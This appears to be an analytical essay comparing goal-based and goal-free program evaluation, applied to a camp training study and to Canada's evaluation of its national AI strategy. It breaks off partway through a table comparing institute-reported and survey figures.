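# Judging AI safety programs by their stated goals or by their actual effects

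## Two ways to evaluate a program: by its goals or without them

Program evaluation is the systematic study of how good an organized effort is, such as a school course, a public health campaign or a national policy. It grew into a profession in the decades after the Second World War, mainly in American education and social services. Since the early 1970s, evaluators have argued over whether to judge a program by its managers' goals or by its actual effects, intended or not. The argument bears on artificial intelligence because governments, companies and researchers now run many programs to make AI safe, most of which have their own goals. A safety program can meet all its written goals without making people any safer, or miss them and still do a lot of unplanned good or harm.

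To evaluate something is to judge its worth. In *AMEE Education Guide no. 29*, written for teachers of medicine, Goldie cites this dictionary definition and concludes that evaluation always involves values, although early evaluators seem to have hoped it would not have to. Someone has to decide what counts as good before any measurement can show whether a program is good.

### The basic terms, at a swimming pool

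Suppose a child drowns in a river in a small town, and the council responds by offering free swimming lessons to eight-year-olds. Forty children sign up. The council's written goal is for them to be able to swim 25 metres by September.

A criterion is a quality on which an evaluator judges the program, in this case the ability to swim. A standard is how much of that quality is enough. Here, at least thirty of the forty children must swim 25 metres without a rest. People who agree on the criterion can still disagree about the standard, and a low enough standard will make almost any program look good.

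The program's outputs are what it produces, such as the number of lessons given and children taught. Its outcomes are what changes afterwards. Suppose 8 of the 40 children could swim the distance in May and 32 could in September, a gain of 24. The program may not have caused all of that gain, because some of the children practiced with a parent over the summer. The counterfactual is what would have happened without the program. If 18 of the 40 would have been able to swim the distance by September anyway, the program's impact, meaning the change it caused, is 32 minus 18, or 14 children. Evaluators can't observe the counterfactual, so they estimate it, for instance by testing eight-year-olds in a similar town that has no free lessons, or by assigning places on the course by lottery and comparing the children who got places with those who didn't.

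A logic model is a chart of how a program's money and activities should lead to its intended results. Here the money pays for pool hours and instructors, the instructors teach, the children learn to swim, and fewer children drown. Each step from one stage to the next is an assumption, and the last is shaky because swimming 25 metres in a warm pool is poor practice for swimming in a cold river in a winter coat.

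A side effect is an effect, good or bad, that the program's goals do not mention. In the swimming course, two shy children become friends, the pensioners who used to swim in the mornings lose their lane, and several overconfident new swimmers start going to the river without an adult, which could defeat the purpose of the course. *What, How, and Why?* (Brandon Youker, 2019) gives an example of both good and bad side effects. A man who joins Alcoholics Anonymous may meet a member who helps him get a job, or one who becomes his drinking companion.

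### Judging by goals

In goal-based evaluation, the evaluator judges a program by how far it achieved its goals. *Who Needs Goals?* (Youker, Zielinski and colleagues, 2016) reports on two teams that evaluated the same training day, one by its goals and one without them. The goal-based team had four steps: identify the goals, make them measurable, measure performance, and compare it with the goals. These steps are easy at the pool. The evaluator reads the council's resolution, settles what "able to swim 25 metres" requires (any stroke, no holding on to the side), tests the forty children on the first of September, and compares the 32 who passed with the number the council wanted.

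The method of judging a program by its goals owes most to Ralph Tyler, an American educationist who worked on the Eight Year Study, which compared how students from "progressive" and conventional high schools later did in college. As Goldie recounts, Tyler came to see evaluation as an appraisal of the program rather than the student, and argued that the test of a program was how well its students had mastered the objectives it had stated beforehand. In the 1960s governments took on a larger role in social policy and spent more on social and educational programs, and the United States made evaluation mandatory. British funders such as the Schools Council soon required it of curriculum projects too. A list of stated goals helps officials account for a budget, because everyone knows in advance what to measure. Evaluators also find it reassuring. Ernest House, who may have been the first to try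 working without one, wrote in 1974 of the "warmth and security" that a goal list provides.

Youker and colleagues quote Melvin Mark, Gary Henry and George Julnes, who write that early evaluators saw their job as testing factual claims drawn from a program's goals. By their account, the evaluators did not ask which outcomes deserved a test, or why, and so prevented any debate about side effects.

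Program administrators can be quite open about what they want an evaluator to leave out. Youker, in *A couple thoughts on the ethical implications of goal-achievement evaluation*, recalls some who told him to look at one area and not at another. When he asked whether the second area was critical and whether the program would suffer if it did badly there, they said yes, but the funders gave no money for it, so the program didn't deliberately attempt anything there. In the same post he lists what people tend to assume about goals: that the funders' and managers' goals are the ones that matter, that everybody has agreed on them, that they stay the same while conditions change, and that somebody could predict the outcomes in the first place. The first three assumptions would probably hold for the council's 25-metre goal, but the last would not, because nobody on the council foresaw the trips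 to the river.

### Scriven's proposal

The philosopher Michael Scriven proposed the opposite approach in his 1972 article "Pros and Cons About Goal-Free Evaluation", published in *Evaluation Comment*. A goal-free evaluator judges a program by all its effects, without knowing its stated goals, or at least without using them. Scriven later wrote that the evaluator finds out what the program is doing "without being cued as to what it is trying to do".

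*Scriven's Goal-Free Evaluation* (Youker, 2024) traces Scriven's idea to product testing by Consumers Union, the American organization behind the magazine *Consumer Reports*. To evaluate a washing machine, its testers choose criteria, set standards, run the machine and compare the results, without asking the manufacturer what the engineers intended. Although this approach was accepted for products, several evaluators told the political scientist Evert Vedung that the profession had met the idea of applying it to social programs with "stunned disbelief".

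Youker is not a neutral source on goal-free evaluation. He studied for his doctorate under Scriven, and he believes they are the only two people with more than one English-language publication on the subject. Much of the published work on it therefore comes from its defenders.

*Goal-Free Evaluation* (Youker and Ingraham, 2014) sets out the case for charitable foundations to evaluate programs without reference to their goals. The case is mainly about attention and bias. An evaluator who knows a program's goals looks for the effects they describe; Vedung called the goals a "mental corset". Scriven compared the search for side effects with drug trials, where testers today must check for more than the effect the drug's maker intended. He also compared the goal-free evaluator with a juror, whom the court keeps away from interested parties because even an offer the juror refuses damages the verdict.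 He complained that evaluators were accepting fine statements of intent in place of evidence of success. A goal-free evaluator also avoids quarrels over which goals are the real ones. These quarrels can be bitter, and the evaluation scholar Michael Patton says he has seen goal-setting start a civil war among a program's stakeholders.

Youker published four principles for this kind of work in 2013. The evaluator should:

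1. identify relevant effects to examine, without referring to the program's goals;
2. find out what happened, without prompting from the goals;
3. determine whether one can logically attribute what happened to the program;
4. determine how far the effects are positive, negative or neutral.

At the pool, an evaluator who followed these principles would watch some lessons and ask the children, their parents, the lifeguards and the morning swimmers what has changed since June. The trips to the river would probably come up. Under the third principle, the evaluator would then have to work out whether the lessons caused them. This is the counterfactual problem again, and it is no easier here than in a goal-based study.

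In the form that Scriven prescribed, the evaluator is not told the program's goals. Youker and Ingraham require an outside evaluator who is independent of the program's funders, managers and staff, and a screener who removes every mention of goals from documents and conversations before it reaches the evaluator. The screener can be an administrative assistant, a third party or even the client, so long as that person has no hand in designing the evaluation or collecting its data. For the swimming course, a clerk would black out the sentence about 25 metres in the council's leaflet and warn the instructors not to talk about targets. The clerk cannot hide the fact that people take swimming lessons to learn to swim, but can withhold the particular target, its standard, and how the council ranks its aims.

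Goal-dismissive evaluation is a form of goal-free evaluation that doesn't use a screener. The evaluator may know the goals but gives them no special weight. An evaluator who hears about the 25 metres treats that distance as one possible outcome among others. Youker suspects that this is the most common form of goal-free evaluation today because of methods from international development such as Most Significant Change, which is based on people's stories of what has changed for them. He also thinks it fits the washing-machine model better than Scriven's own version does because, as far as he knows, the testers at Consumers Union don't ask what a manufacturer wanted but take no precautions against learning it.

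Sometimes a program has no stated goals to screen from the evaluator, so any evaluation of it is goal-free by default. In 2005, anonymous donors promised to pay college tuition for graduates of the public high schools in Kalamazoo, Michigan, and declined to say what they hoped to achieve. People have since guessed that the donors wanted better schooling, economic revival or a social experiment.

Most AI safety programs publish their goals on websites and in press releases, so it is nearly impossible to keep an evaluator from learning them. That leaves the goal-dismissive form, in which the evaluator knows the goals but gives them no extra weight. No one can check from outside that the evaluator did this, whereas a reader can check whether a screener kept the goals hidden.

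### Objections and replies

Marvin Alkin, an evaluation scholar, answered Scriven in 1972 with a piece called "Wider Context Goals and Goal-Based Evaluators". The title points to a complaint critics have made ever since, that an evaluator who sets aside the program's goals still has to judge by something and will bring in other goals, possibly personal ones. The evaluator Jane Davidson, whom Youker and Ingraham quote, replies that this would be true only of an incompetent evaluation. A competent evaluator draws on valid and defensible sources of value, she argues, and relying on the preferences of program staff instead is no great improvement. This is a fair point against anyone who thinks the program's own goals are neutral, but Davidson still needs to explain which sources are valid, and that is hard to do for programs. The criteria for a toothbrush are obvious because everybody knows what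 it is for, but Youker and Ingraham admit that the criteria for a neighborhood revitalization scheme seem vague and debatable. Product testers also judge by a purpose, the buyer's rather than the maker's, but a social program often has no single buyer.

Other critics doubted that goal-free evaluation could be done at all. Irvine, in 1979, treated it as rhetoric with little practical application. William Shadish, Thomas Cook and Laura Leviton wrote in their 1991 book *Foundations of Program Evaluation* that it had drawn wide criticism for its "lack of operations by which to conduct it". Youker and Ingraham answer that it does not need to be a complete method. They describe it as a position on goals, which an evaluator can combine with interviews, surveys, experiments or almost any other method that does not itself depend on goals. Youker later collected twelve cases to show what practitioners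 do. Six used blinding or a screener, and five were goal-dismissive. Ten relied on semi-structured interviews, eight on observation and seven on documents.

The twelve cases show that people can evaluate a program without using its goals, but they are weaker evidence that people do it well. Youker chose cases with enough documentation to study, not a random sample. In eleven of them, the evaluators arrived during or after the program and had no control over who took part. Youker acknowledges that this design cannot establish whether the program caused what they found. Evaluators who ask people what has changed will find many outcomes, but showing that the program caused them requires a comparison, and most of these studies had none.

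Another objection is that a search for all effects has no end. The swimming lessons also affect the pool's water bill, the children's bedtimes and local sales of goggles. Scriven answered that every evaluator who looks for side effects faces "thousands of possibly relevant variables", and that having a handful picked out in advance is "scarcely a drop in the bucket". This answer works only against goal-based evaluators who also look for side effects. Those who don't have a shorter and cheaper job, which a client on a small budget may reasonably prefer. Youker and Ingraham advise evaluators to begin by describing what the program does and whom it serves, because the outcomes worth measuring will often then become clear. They concede that novices go through considerable anxiety first. Youker's principles don't remove the difficulty either, since they tell the evaluator to examine "relevant"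 effects but leave the evaluator to decide alone what is relevant.

Walsh (1980), in *An Empirical, Evaluative Comparison of the Goal-Based and Goal-Free Approaches*, used both methods at the same time to evaluate a short workshop for health care professionals. The goal-free evaluation took more time, called for different expertise, and needed an extra person as screener. The goal-based evaluation met the requirements of the task better because its purpose, evidence and reporting were consistent with one another. The goal-free evaluation was better at raising issues to consider and other ways of looking at the program. The study covered only one workshop, and Walsh found faults in his own way of comparing the two methods, but most of the literature offers less evidence. Youker and Ingraham knew of only two dissertations on goal-free evaluation, neither of them Walsh's, and they describe the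 arguments on both sides as mostly theoretical.

By Scriven's sensible standard, goal-free evaluation proves its value if it sometimes finds something significant enough to justify the cost. Some evaluations seem to have met this standard. One, of a consortium for new farmers, found an important effect that no goal mentioned and that justified continuing the program. Scriven also wrote in 1991 that every pure goal-free evaluation he knew of that followed a goal-based one had uncovered substantial new side effects. This is his own impression of a method he invented, and nobody has run the series of comparisons that would test it.

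The last complaint is that clients are entitled to know whether a program met its goals. The council, for example, paid for the lessons so that children would learn to swim. Goal-free evaluators reply that if the program is doing what its managers intend, a competent evaluator will notice, because success is itself an effect. They also reply that Scriven never meant to abolish goal-based evaluation. He wanted his method as "only part of the total evaluation battery", and in eleven of Youker's twelve cases it supplemented a goal-based evaluation. An evaluator can also start without knowing the goals, write down the effects, and only then read the goals.

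The second answer is sound, but it concedes that the goal-free method should not be used alone. The first answer overlooks missed goals. A goal that the program reached will show up among its effects, but one that it missed may leave no trace, and an evaluator who never heard of that goal cannot report the failure. This problem is worst for safety programs, because they aim to prevent something from happening. Parents at a pool, for example, won't mention a child who would have drowned without the program. When an organization has made a public promise, it is also useful to know whether it kept that promise, regardless of the program's effects, and an evaluator has to read the promise to find out.

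### What makes an effect good or bad

Youker's fourth principle has the evaluator sort effects into positive, negative and neutral, which requires a standard for what counts as good. A goal-based evaluator borrows that standard from the program's managers and counts an effect as good if they were aiming at it.

Scriven's answer was to compare a program's effects with the needs of the people it affects. The town's children need to get out of the river alive if they fall in. By that standard, 25 metres of breaststroke is worth something, learning to float fully dressed would be worth more, and the unsupervised trips to the river count heavily against the course. The verdict doesn't depend on the council's goal, but it isn't just the evaluator's personal preference either, because anyone can argue about what the children need. However, somebody has to find out what those needs are, and lifeguards,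 parents and pensioners may disagree about them as stubbornly as managers do about goals.

Vedung dropped the needs assessment from goal-free evaluation, in what he called a "consciously idiosyncratic reinterpretation" of Scriven. His evaluator avoids "the rhetorical bog" of both goals and needs and spends the time on more pressing tasks. Youker agrees with Vedung that a needs assessment is unnecessary. He points out that his first goal-free evaluation, which he did in 2005 under Scriven's supervision, had no separate needs assessment. At Scriven's suggestion, however, he did report what needs the organization appeared to be addressing, judging by what it did.

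Dropping the needs assessment saves time, but evaluators still need a way to decide which effects are good. Often this is easy, since nobody needs a theory to see that a drowned child is a bad result and a new friendship a pleasant one. Vedung and Youker can presumably rely on that sort of agreement much of the time, but it isn't enough when a program has both good and bad effects. After the swimming course, fourteen more children can swim, but five now play by the river alone and a dozen pensioners have stopped exercising. Whether the course did more good than harm depends on how one weighs these effects against each other, and there is no common-sense agreement on how to do that.

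An evaluator could ask the people affected to weigh the outcomes. The Participatory Assessment of Development, one of the development methods in Youker's sample, has community members rank them together. The evaluator must still choose who takes part and how much weight to give each opinion. Goldie cites House's list of ethical fallacies in evaluation, which includes both giving all opinions equal weight as if no bias were at work and giving the powerful extra weight because they are powerful. The evaluator could instead describe the effects and let readers judge them. This is honest, but it does not satisfy the fourth principle, and arguably it is not evaluation.

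Scriven's position is the stronger one. A written account of what people need can be wrong, but critics can read it and challenge it. An evaluator who doesn't write one still relies on values, and those values affect the report without being stated, which is close to what Alkin's side suspected from the start. Anyone who follows Vedung should at least say which effects count as good, for whom, and who decided this.

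### Four questions for any evaluation

Evaluating a program by its goals has another weakness when people know the evaluation is coming. According to Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. People who are judged by a number learn to raise it, which is often easier than improving what it was meant to measure. Swimming instructors who are judged by a 25-metre test, for example, will drill children for that test and may suggest that the weakest stay home on the day of the test. Goal-free evaluation avoids this problem at first, because people can't prepare for criteria they don't know about, but the advantage lasts only until the first report comes out.

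Few published evaluations follow either method in its pure form. Four questions bring out what a given one can support, whatever its label:

1. Who set the criteria? The managers, the funders, the evaluator and the people affected would each choose differently. The case to watch for is the self-referential criterion, one that the judged organization writes, interprets or can change itself, as if the swimming instructors could announce in late August that 15 metres now counts.

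2. Which effects did the evaluator look for? When a report is silent about side effects, there may have been none, or nobody may have checked. Only the methods section can tell a reader which.

3. What was the counterfactual? An evaluator who names none has measured outcomes at best, like a council that claims all 24 new swimmers when its lessons account for 14.

4. How independent was the evaluator? Evaluator independence is freedom from the judged organization in money, access, choice of questions and publication. These come apart in practice. An evaluator may take no fee and still see only the documents that the organization hands over, or may see everything and need its permission to publish. Money can also work at a distance: evaluators, as Goldie notes, are often vulnerable to the people who will award the next contract.

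## One training program evaluated both ways at once

Youker and colleagues compared the two methods directly by having two teams evaluate the same program at the same time and telling only one team the program's goals. The program was a one-day course at a summer camp for people with disabilities. Thirty master's students in occupational therapy, which helps people manage everyday tasks, taught more than forty camp staff how to feed and dress campers and move them, for instance from a wheelchair to a bed. The students had to plan and run the course for their degree, and they were also the intended users of the evaluations, which would help them restructure later courses.

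The thirteen evaluators were also students, from a graduate social work class on program evaluation. The researchers randomly assigned seven to a goal-based team and six to a goal-free team. Six of the thirteen had not yet completed any graduate credits.

### Keeping the goals from one team

The class instructor acted as the goal-free team's screener and handled its contact with the camp and the trainers. Each team had its own lessons and handbook. The goal-free handbook listed the documents most likely to reveal the goals and included a log for recording leaks. All thirteen students signed a contract not to discuss the evaluations with the other team, and the goal-free students did not meet the trainers until the day of the course.

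These precautions were more careful than most evaluators would manage, but they had two weak points. First, the instructor also trained both teams and supervised them every week. Youker and Ingraham want the screener to have no part in designing the evaluation. A supervisor who knows the goals can steer a team unintentionally, just by asking why it has left something out.

The second was that both teams used the same two ready-made tests. One, from an earlier evaluation, tested the staff on dressing, feeding and transferring before and after the course. The other was a questionnaire on feeding by the occupational therapy faculty. The goal-free team did not look at the results until it had finished collecting its data, but the questions alone would give anyone a fair idea of what the faculty wanted the staff to learn. The team also guessed at the course's goals in its report, and one of the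 trainers found this "very helpful" for rethinking them.

### What each list of criteria would have missed

The goal-based team judged the course on five criteria: safety, the trainers' competence, efficient organization, comprehensiveness, and whether staff retained and applied what they had learned. The goal-free team used six: whether the course was understandable, educational, organized, approachable, flexible and applicable. Both lists cover organization and learning, and "applicable" overlaps with whether staff applied the training.

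The most worrying difference is that the goal-free list leaves out safety. A badly done transfer can injure both the camper and the counselor. A course that taught staff a dangerous way to lift someone would still do well on all six criteria if it were clear, friendly, well organized and easy to apply. The goal-free evaluators did go back to watch staff use the techniques at the camp, so they might have noticed an accident, but they would have been less likely to notice a risky habit that had not yet hurt anybody.

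The goal-based list leaves out flexibility. The goal-free team gave the trainers credit for adapting when something unplanned happened with a gait belt (a belt that a carer fastens around a person's waist to hold on to while moving them). One trainer later said that nobody would have expected "the gait belt situation", and thought the goal-free team could include such things because it was less focused on goals. Scriven hoped for this kind of finding, although it concerns how the trainers taught and not a side effect of the course.

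Most of the goal-free criteria describe the teaching, not its effects. The camp existed for the campers, but neither list has a criterion for how they fared, unless safety covers part of it. The goal-free team had also prepared two-thirds of its observation checklist before the course began, so those items cannot have come from watching it. They presumably reflect the students' own idea of a good course, as Alkin's side had warned.

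The teams also differed in how they reached a verdict. The goal-based team wrote thirteen grading scales covering all its criteria but gave no overall grade. The goal-free team wrote a grading scale for only one criterion, "applicable", yet combined all six into a single conclusion by adding up weighted scores. With different weights, the same observations could produce a different verdict.

Neither team had a comparison group. This hardly matters for measuring what staff learned on the day, because few people would learn how to transfer a camper in a single day without training. It matters more for measuring how they worked at the camp afterwards, since they would also have learned on the job and from one another.

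### What the readers thought of the two reports

The thirty trainers read both reports and rated each on 25 pairs of opposite adjectives, such as useless and useful or biased and objective, from -3 (worst) to +3 (best). The goal-based report averaged 1.91 and the goal-free report 2.00. A statistical test gave a p-value of 0.0736, which means that if there were no real difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 7 times in 100. That misses the usual cutoff of 5 in 100. Youker and colleagues call the result marginally significant and conclude that readers viewed the goal-free report slightly more favorably.

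Their own counts support a different reading. The table gives each rating's share of the 745 that the researchers counted for each report:

| Rating | Goal-based report | Goal-free report |
|---|---|---|
| +3 | 33.3% | 39.1% |
| +2 | 39.5% | 36.9% |
| +1 | 20.1% | 10.2% |
| 0 | 3.9% | 12.1% |
| -1 | 0.5% | 1.7% |
| -2 | 0.1% | none |
| -3 | 2.6% | none |

The goal-free report has the higher average only because the goal-based report received nineteen ratings of -3, shown in the bottom row. Without them, the goal-based report would average 2.03, slightly more than the goal-free report. Each reader gave 25 ratings per report, so one person could have given all nineteen, either because they disliked the report or because they read the scale backwards.

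The nearly significant p-value reflects a difference in which the goal-free report did worse. The researchers used the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which compares the share of each report's ratings at or below each point on the scale and finds the largest difference. Here the largest difference is at zero, where about 14% of the goal-free report's ratings were neutral or negative, compared with 7% of the goal-based report's.

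Even that gap deserves little weight. The test treats some 1,500 ratings as unrelated, but they came from only thirty people, and someone who dislikes a report will mark it down on many adjectives at once. The natural comparison would have been between each reader's two sets of ratings, but the researchers could not match them because they had not labeled the forms. According to the paper, readers rated the goal-based report first and the goal-free one second, so the order may have affected the scores.

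A week later, 26 of the trainers took part in a focus group. Fourteen preferred the goal-based report and nine preferred the goal-free one, while others saw little reason to favor either. Those who preferred the goal-based report often said they "knew how to read" it. Some who preferred the goal-free report liked its wider view of what staff could do.

The survey average and the focus group seem to conflict, partly because one very harsh reader can pull down an average but has only one vote in a focus group. Counting the positive ratings instead of averaging gives 692 for the goal-based report and 642 for the goal-free one, which fits the focus group quite well. The questions also differed. The goal-free report had its clearest lead on being fair and careful, and a reader can think one report is fairer but still find the other more useful for planning next year's course.

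Some of the preferences may have had little to do with either method. In a 2014 write-up of the study, Alayna Zielinski, one of the researchers, traced many of them to how readable the reports were and how specific their recommendations were. In the survey's written comments, many readers discussed tables of contents, charts and formatting. The researchers had tried to keep such things equal by giving both teams the same headings and page limits, then editing out errors, ambiguities and differences of style. One reader found the reports so similar that she "couldn't really separate them". These steps made the comparison fairer, but they may also have removed some real differences in how clearly each method lets evaluators write.

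### How little the study can prove

The researchers assigned thirteen students at random, but they had only one team and one report for each method. One good writer, or one student who had worked in a nursing home, could account for any difference between the reports, including the goal-free team's omission of a safety criterion. The students were also working for course credit while taking other classes, and most professional evaluators have more experience and more at stake.

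The choice of readers probably helped the goal-based report. The trainers were reading judgments of their own work, and they knew what they had been trying to teach. One complained that the goal-free results focused on "minor details, not actual goals". That may be a fair criticism, but people who plan a course tend to think that whatever they left out of its goals is minor. The camp staff, the campers and their families might have disagreed, but the researchers did not ask them. The occupational therapy instructors declined to be interviewed and deferred to their students.

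The larger gap is that nobody checked which report was more accurate. Readers can find a report useful even when it is wrong, particularly if it is clearly written and reaches the conclusions they hoped for. The two teams reached broadly similar conclusions about the quality of the course, and Youker and colleagues say that this validates both. The agreement is weak support because the teams shared an instructor, a class and two tests, so they would tend to make the same mistakes.

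### Why evaluators leave the goals out

The camp course is also one of the twelve goal-free evaluations that Youker compared in 2019. The others include a respite service for people with dementia, a housing project in Hawaii and four methods from international development. The two most common reasons for working without goals, each given in five cases, were to find unexpected or poorly defined outcomes and to deal with complicated programs. Preventing bias, one of Scriven's main arguments for the method, was given as a reason in only three cases.

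Goal-based evaluation is hard to use on complex projects because managers have to write measurable goals well in advance. After a hurricane or in the middle of a peacebuilding project, they may not know what will need doing, and the effects of their work may take years to appear and be hard to trace to any one cause. The United States Agency for International Development has endorsed goal-free evaluation of humanitarian aid projects for this reason.

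Eleven of the twelve evaluations aimed at least partly to improve a program. The other, of an effort to cut costs at colleges, was done purely for accountability and decision-making. Youker plausibly suggests that this is because administrators who agree to give up control over what an evaluator looks for probably want to learn something. If so, the twelve cases are weak evidence of how the method would work on an organization that has a lot to lose from a bad report. The evidence also comes from the evaluators' own accounts of their work.

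The twelve cases may not all belong together. The evaluators in four of them did not think of their method as goal-free, and Youker classified it that way himself. In *Dismissing the goals*, Youker, Ford and Bayer (2017) reviewed four such methods and interviewed their creators. The methods relied mainly on what a project's intended beneficiaries said had changed. Ignoring goals can also be hard to distinguish from hiding them. Youker counts one development method, the Qualitative Impact Protocol, as goal-dismissive, but in *Managing relationships in qualitative impact evaluation*, Goshu, Mvula and colleagues describe a trial of it in Ethiopia and Malawi that used double-blind interviews to reduce confirmation bias. The team removed the blinding in stages afterwards.

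### The other side-by-side comparisons

Two doctoral dissertations, by John Evers in 1980 and Youker in 2011, had already compared how useful people found each method. According to Youker and colleagues, neither found a significant difference. Evers randomly assigned evaluators to be trained in one method or the other, then sent them to real projects. The project directors rated the two kinds of report about the same, although the goal-free evaluators gave themselves lower marks for parts of their on-site work. A small study can easily miss a real difference, so finding no significant difference does not show that the methods are equally useful.

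Walsh used both methods to evaluate a workshop for health care professionals and found that they differed on almost every point of comparison. The goal-based evaluator worked like a technician, and the goal-free one more like an archaeologist or anthropologist. This doesn't contradict the other results, because Walsh compared how the evaluations worked rather than readers' opinions of the reports, and methods that feel very different to carry out can still produce reports that clients find about equally useful.

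These four studies, two of them involving Youker, are nearly all the direct evidence from half a century of argument, and none established which method is more accurate. To find out, researchers would need to have many teams use each method on a program whose effects were already well measured, then check every report against those measurements.

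## Canada's evaluation of its own AI strategy

The ministry that runs Canada's national AI strategy has evaluated it only against its goals. But the ministry's evaluators also collected figures on Canada's overall performance in AI, and some of them do not fit well with the strategy's own results.

Canada announced the world's first national AI strategy, the Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy, in 2017. The first phase cost C$125 million, spent mainly on research talent. The second phase, worth C$443.8 million between 2021 and 2031, also helps businesses adopt AI and sell AI products. The ministry in charge is Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), and its own Audit and Evaluation Branch wrote the *Evaluation of the Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2.0* (2025).

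This is a general AI strategy, and safety is a small part of it. The largest sum, $208 million, goes to CIFAR, a non-profit research organization that funds professors called Canada CIFAR AI Chairs. Five business networks known as innovation clusters get $125 million. Three national AI institutes get $60 million for their work with companies: Toronto's Vector Institute, Montreal's Mila and Edmonton's Amii. Another $40 million pays for computing power. The remaining part, $8.6 million for AI standards, is arguably the closest to safety. The evaluators left it out because the Standards Council of Canada, which receives the money, is a Crown corporation, a government-owned company.

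Some of the strategy's money reaches safety researchers. CIFAR lists AI safety among its chairs' subjects, alongside drug discovery and autonomous systems. But Canada's main safety program, the new AI Safety Institute, is separate. *Canada launches Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024) gives the institute's budget as $50 million over five years, and ISED (2025) does not plan to evaluate it until 2029–30. The evaluation of the strategy therefore does not show how well Canada is doing on AI safety, but a ministry would probably use similar targets and evidence to judge a safety program.

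### Questions taken from the strategy's goals

The evaluators asked eleven questions. One was whether Canada needed the strategy, and another was whether its funding model was efficient. Each of the other nine asked about an outcome in the strategy's logic model, and none of those outcomes mentions safety. For example, one outcome is that Canada produces a growing number of highly qualified people in AI, so the evaluators asked to what extent it was doing so.

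The evaluators reviewed documents, research literature and the program's performance data, and carried out 38 interviews and four case studies. They also used five surveys, with replies from 72 of 120 chairs, 34 of 61 leaders of cluster projects, and 169 of 674 companies that had worked with the institutes. Only 20% of Amii's partners replied. The ministry surveyed the partners of Amii and Mila, but Vector surveyed its own.

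The interviewees were six ministry managers, fourteen executives or board members of the funded organizations, fifteen chairs and scientific advisers, and three members of a CIFAR program committee. All of them had some part in the strategy. A researcher who had left Canada, or a company that an institute had turned away, might have given a different account. The evaluators also consulted the strategy's stakeholders about which projects to use as case studies.

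### Results against targets

Measured against its targets, the second phase did very well. Most of these targets were for March 2026, and the program beat many of them at least two years early:

| Measure | Target | Latest result |
|---|---|---|
| Engagements by the institutes | 450 | 907 |
| Active partnerships | 250 | 357 |
| Graduates supervised by chairs, per year | 160 | 310 |
| Active research teams | 150 | 360 |
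| Peer-reviewed publications per year | 550 | 1,164 to 1,402 |
| Projects on AI's social implications, per year | 2 | 14 to 25 |
| Partner organizations | 800 | 713 |
| Funded chairs | 135 | 129 |
| Tortoise Global AI Index, rank in the G7 | 4th | 3rd |
| Stanford Global AI Vibrancy Index, rank | 2nd | 3rd |

The widest margins are all on counts of what the funded organizations did themselves. Canada met one target and missed the other on the two international rankings, which were compiled by outsiders. The evaluators do not specify which countries the Stanford rank covers. In CIFAR's *AICan* (2023), a report on the strategy's impact, Canada was fifth in the world on that index, behind the United States, China, India and Britain, so third place is presumably a rank within the G7.

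The evaluators reported that the computing project fell one to two years behind on most of its activities and spent nothing in 2022–23, when it should have spent about $619,000. Interviewees also complained that nobody was coordinating the many federal AI programs.

### How hard the targets were

Several of the targets would have been difficult to miss. The institutes already had 314 active partnerships in 2021–22, the first year of the second phase, so they could have lost a fifth of them and still met the 2026 target of 250. They also had 175 research teams that year, against a target of 150. The target of 160 graduates a year equals about 1.2 for each of the planned 135 chairs, but the chairs were already averaging 2.1 in 2022–23. The three institutes would have exceeded the target for AI's social implications, the closest thing to a safety target on the list, by running one project each.

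The first phase had the same problem. In an evaluation of its funding for CIFAR, ISED (2022) counted 202 partnerships against a target of 46, and 118 occasions on which chairs advised on AI policy internationally against a target of 5. Results that far above a target suggest whoever set it had little idea of what to expect, or wanted to be sure of meeting it. The evaluation made two recommendations, neither of which was to set harder targets.

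In its *Management Response and Action Plan* (2022), ISED's science branch committed to working with CIFAR on a new measurement strategy, including its indicators, targets and data sources. CIFAR thus had a say in the targets used to judge its own work. The evaluators don't explain who chose the institutes' business targets, such as the 450 engagements.

There are innocent reasons for involving CIFAR, since it knows better than ministry officials what its chairs can do and what data it can collect. Nobody in 2021 or early 2022 could have foreseen how much demand for AI training would grow after ChatGPT's release. That might excuse the target for engagements, but it does not excuse setting the target for partnerships below the number the institutes already had.

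The data on results also come from the recipients. CIFAR's 2023 figures for graduates at the three institutes (53, 65 and 136) add up to the evaluators' number for that year, 254, and the partnership figures match as well. The recipients' counts may be right, but in 2022 the branch had found double counting and unusually high values in what CIFAR's researchers reported about themselves, and had brought in outside data to check some of the indicators.

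### Canada's falling share of elite researchers

The least favorable figure in the evaluation comes from the Paulson Institute, an American think tank. Canada's share of the world's top 0.5% of AI researchers fell from 10% in 2019, when it ranked second to the United States, to 3% in 2022, when it ranked sixth.

Most of this fall happened during the first phase, so the second phase can't have caused much of it. Funding for the second phase began in 2021, and the Government of Canada (2022) formally launched it only in June 2022. A professor who became a chair in late 2021 would hardly have had time to hire students, let alone change a national ranking. Canada's share might have fallen further without the strategy.

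The evaluators explain Canada's falling share of elite AI researchers by saying that its research capacity kept growing but other countries' grew faster. This may well be right, but even if the number of elite researchers in Canada had merely stayed the same, the world total would have had to more than triple in three years to bring the share down from 10% to 3%. The evaluators give only the shares, so readers can't tell whether Canada lost elite researchers or just failed to keep pace. The group is also small enough that a few people could noticeably shift the percentages.

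ISED's evaluators placed this figure under a finding that the strategy had strengthened Canadian research, attracted top talent from around the world and kept researchers in the country. Canada could do all of this and still fall behind other countries. But one of the two ultimate outcomes in the logic model is that Canada's "AI research competitiveness is maintained", and competitiveness is relative to other countries. Given that goal, the share of elite researchers is a better test than the number of chairs. That test requires data from several years into the second phase, which the evaluators did not have.

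The evaluators also cite low business adoption of AI as proof that Canada needs the strategy, even though helping businesses adopt AI is one of the second phase's purposes. In 2024 only 4.7% of Canadian firms had adopted AI, which ranked Canada 28th in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. It is fair not to call this a failure, since $185 million over five years for clusters and institutes was unlikely to transform a national economy. But the ministry would probably have counted high adoption as a success, and a figure that is taken to support the program whether it is high or low doesn't test whether the program works.

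### Did all of Amii's partners improve their products, or half?

Amii reported that 100% of its industry partners had new or improved products, services or processes in 2024–25. Mila reported 67% and Vector 79%, against a target of 30 to 50%. In surveys of the three institutes' partners, however, only 53% said they had developed a new AI solution after working with an institute. The evaluators noticed that the survey results were more moderate and attributed this to the institutes' focus on early-stage work.

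The main reason is simpler. The institutes counted new or improved products, and the 53% covers only new ones. A further 28% of the survey answers were about improving an existing solution. Adding these together for each institute makes the two sources easier to compare:

| Institute | Its own figure | Survey: new solution | Survey: new or improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amii | 100% | 32 of 67 (48%) | 44 of 67 (66%) |
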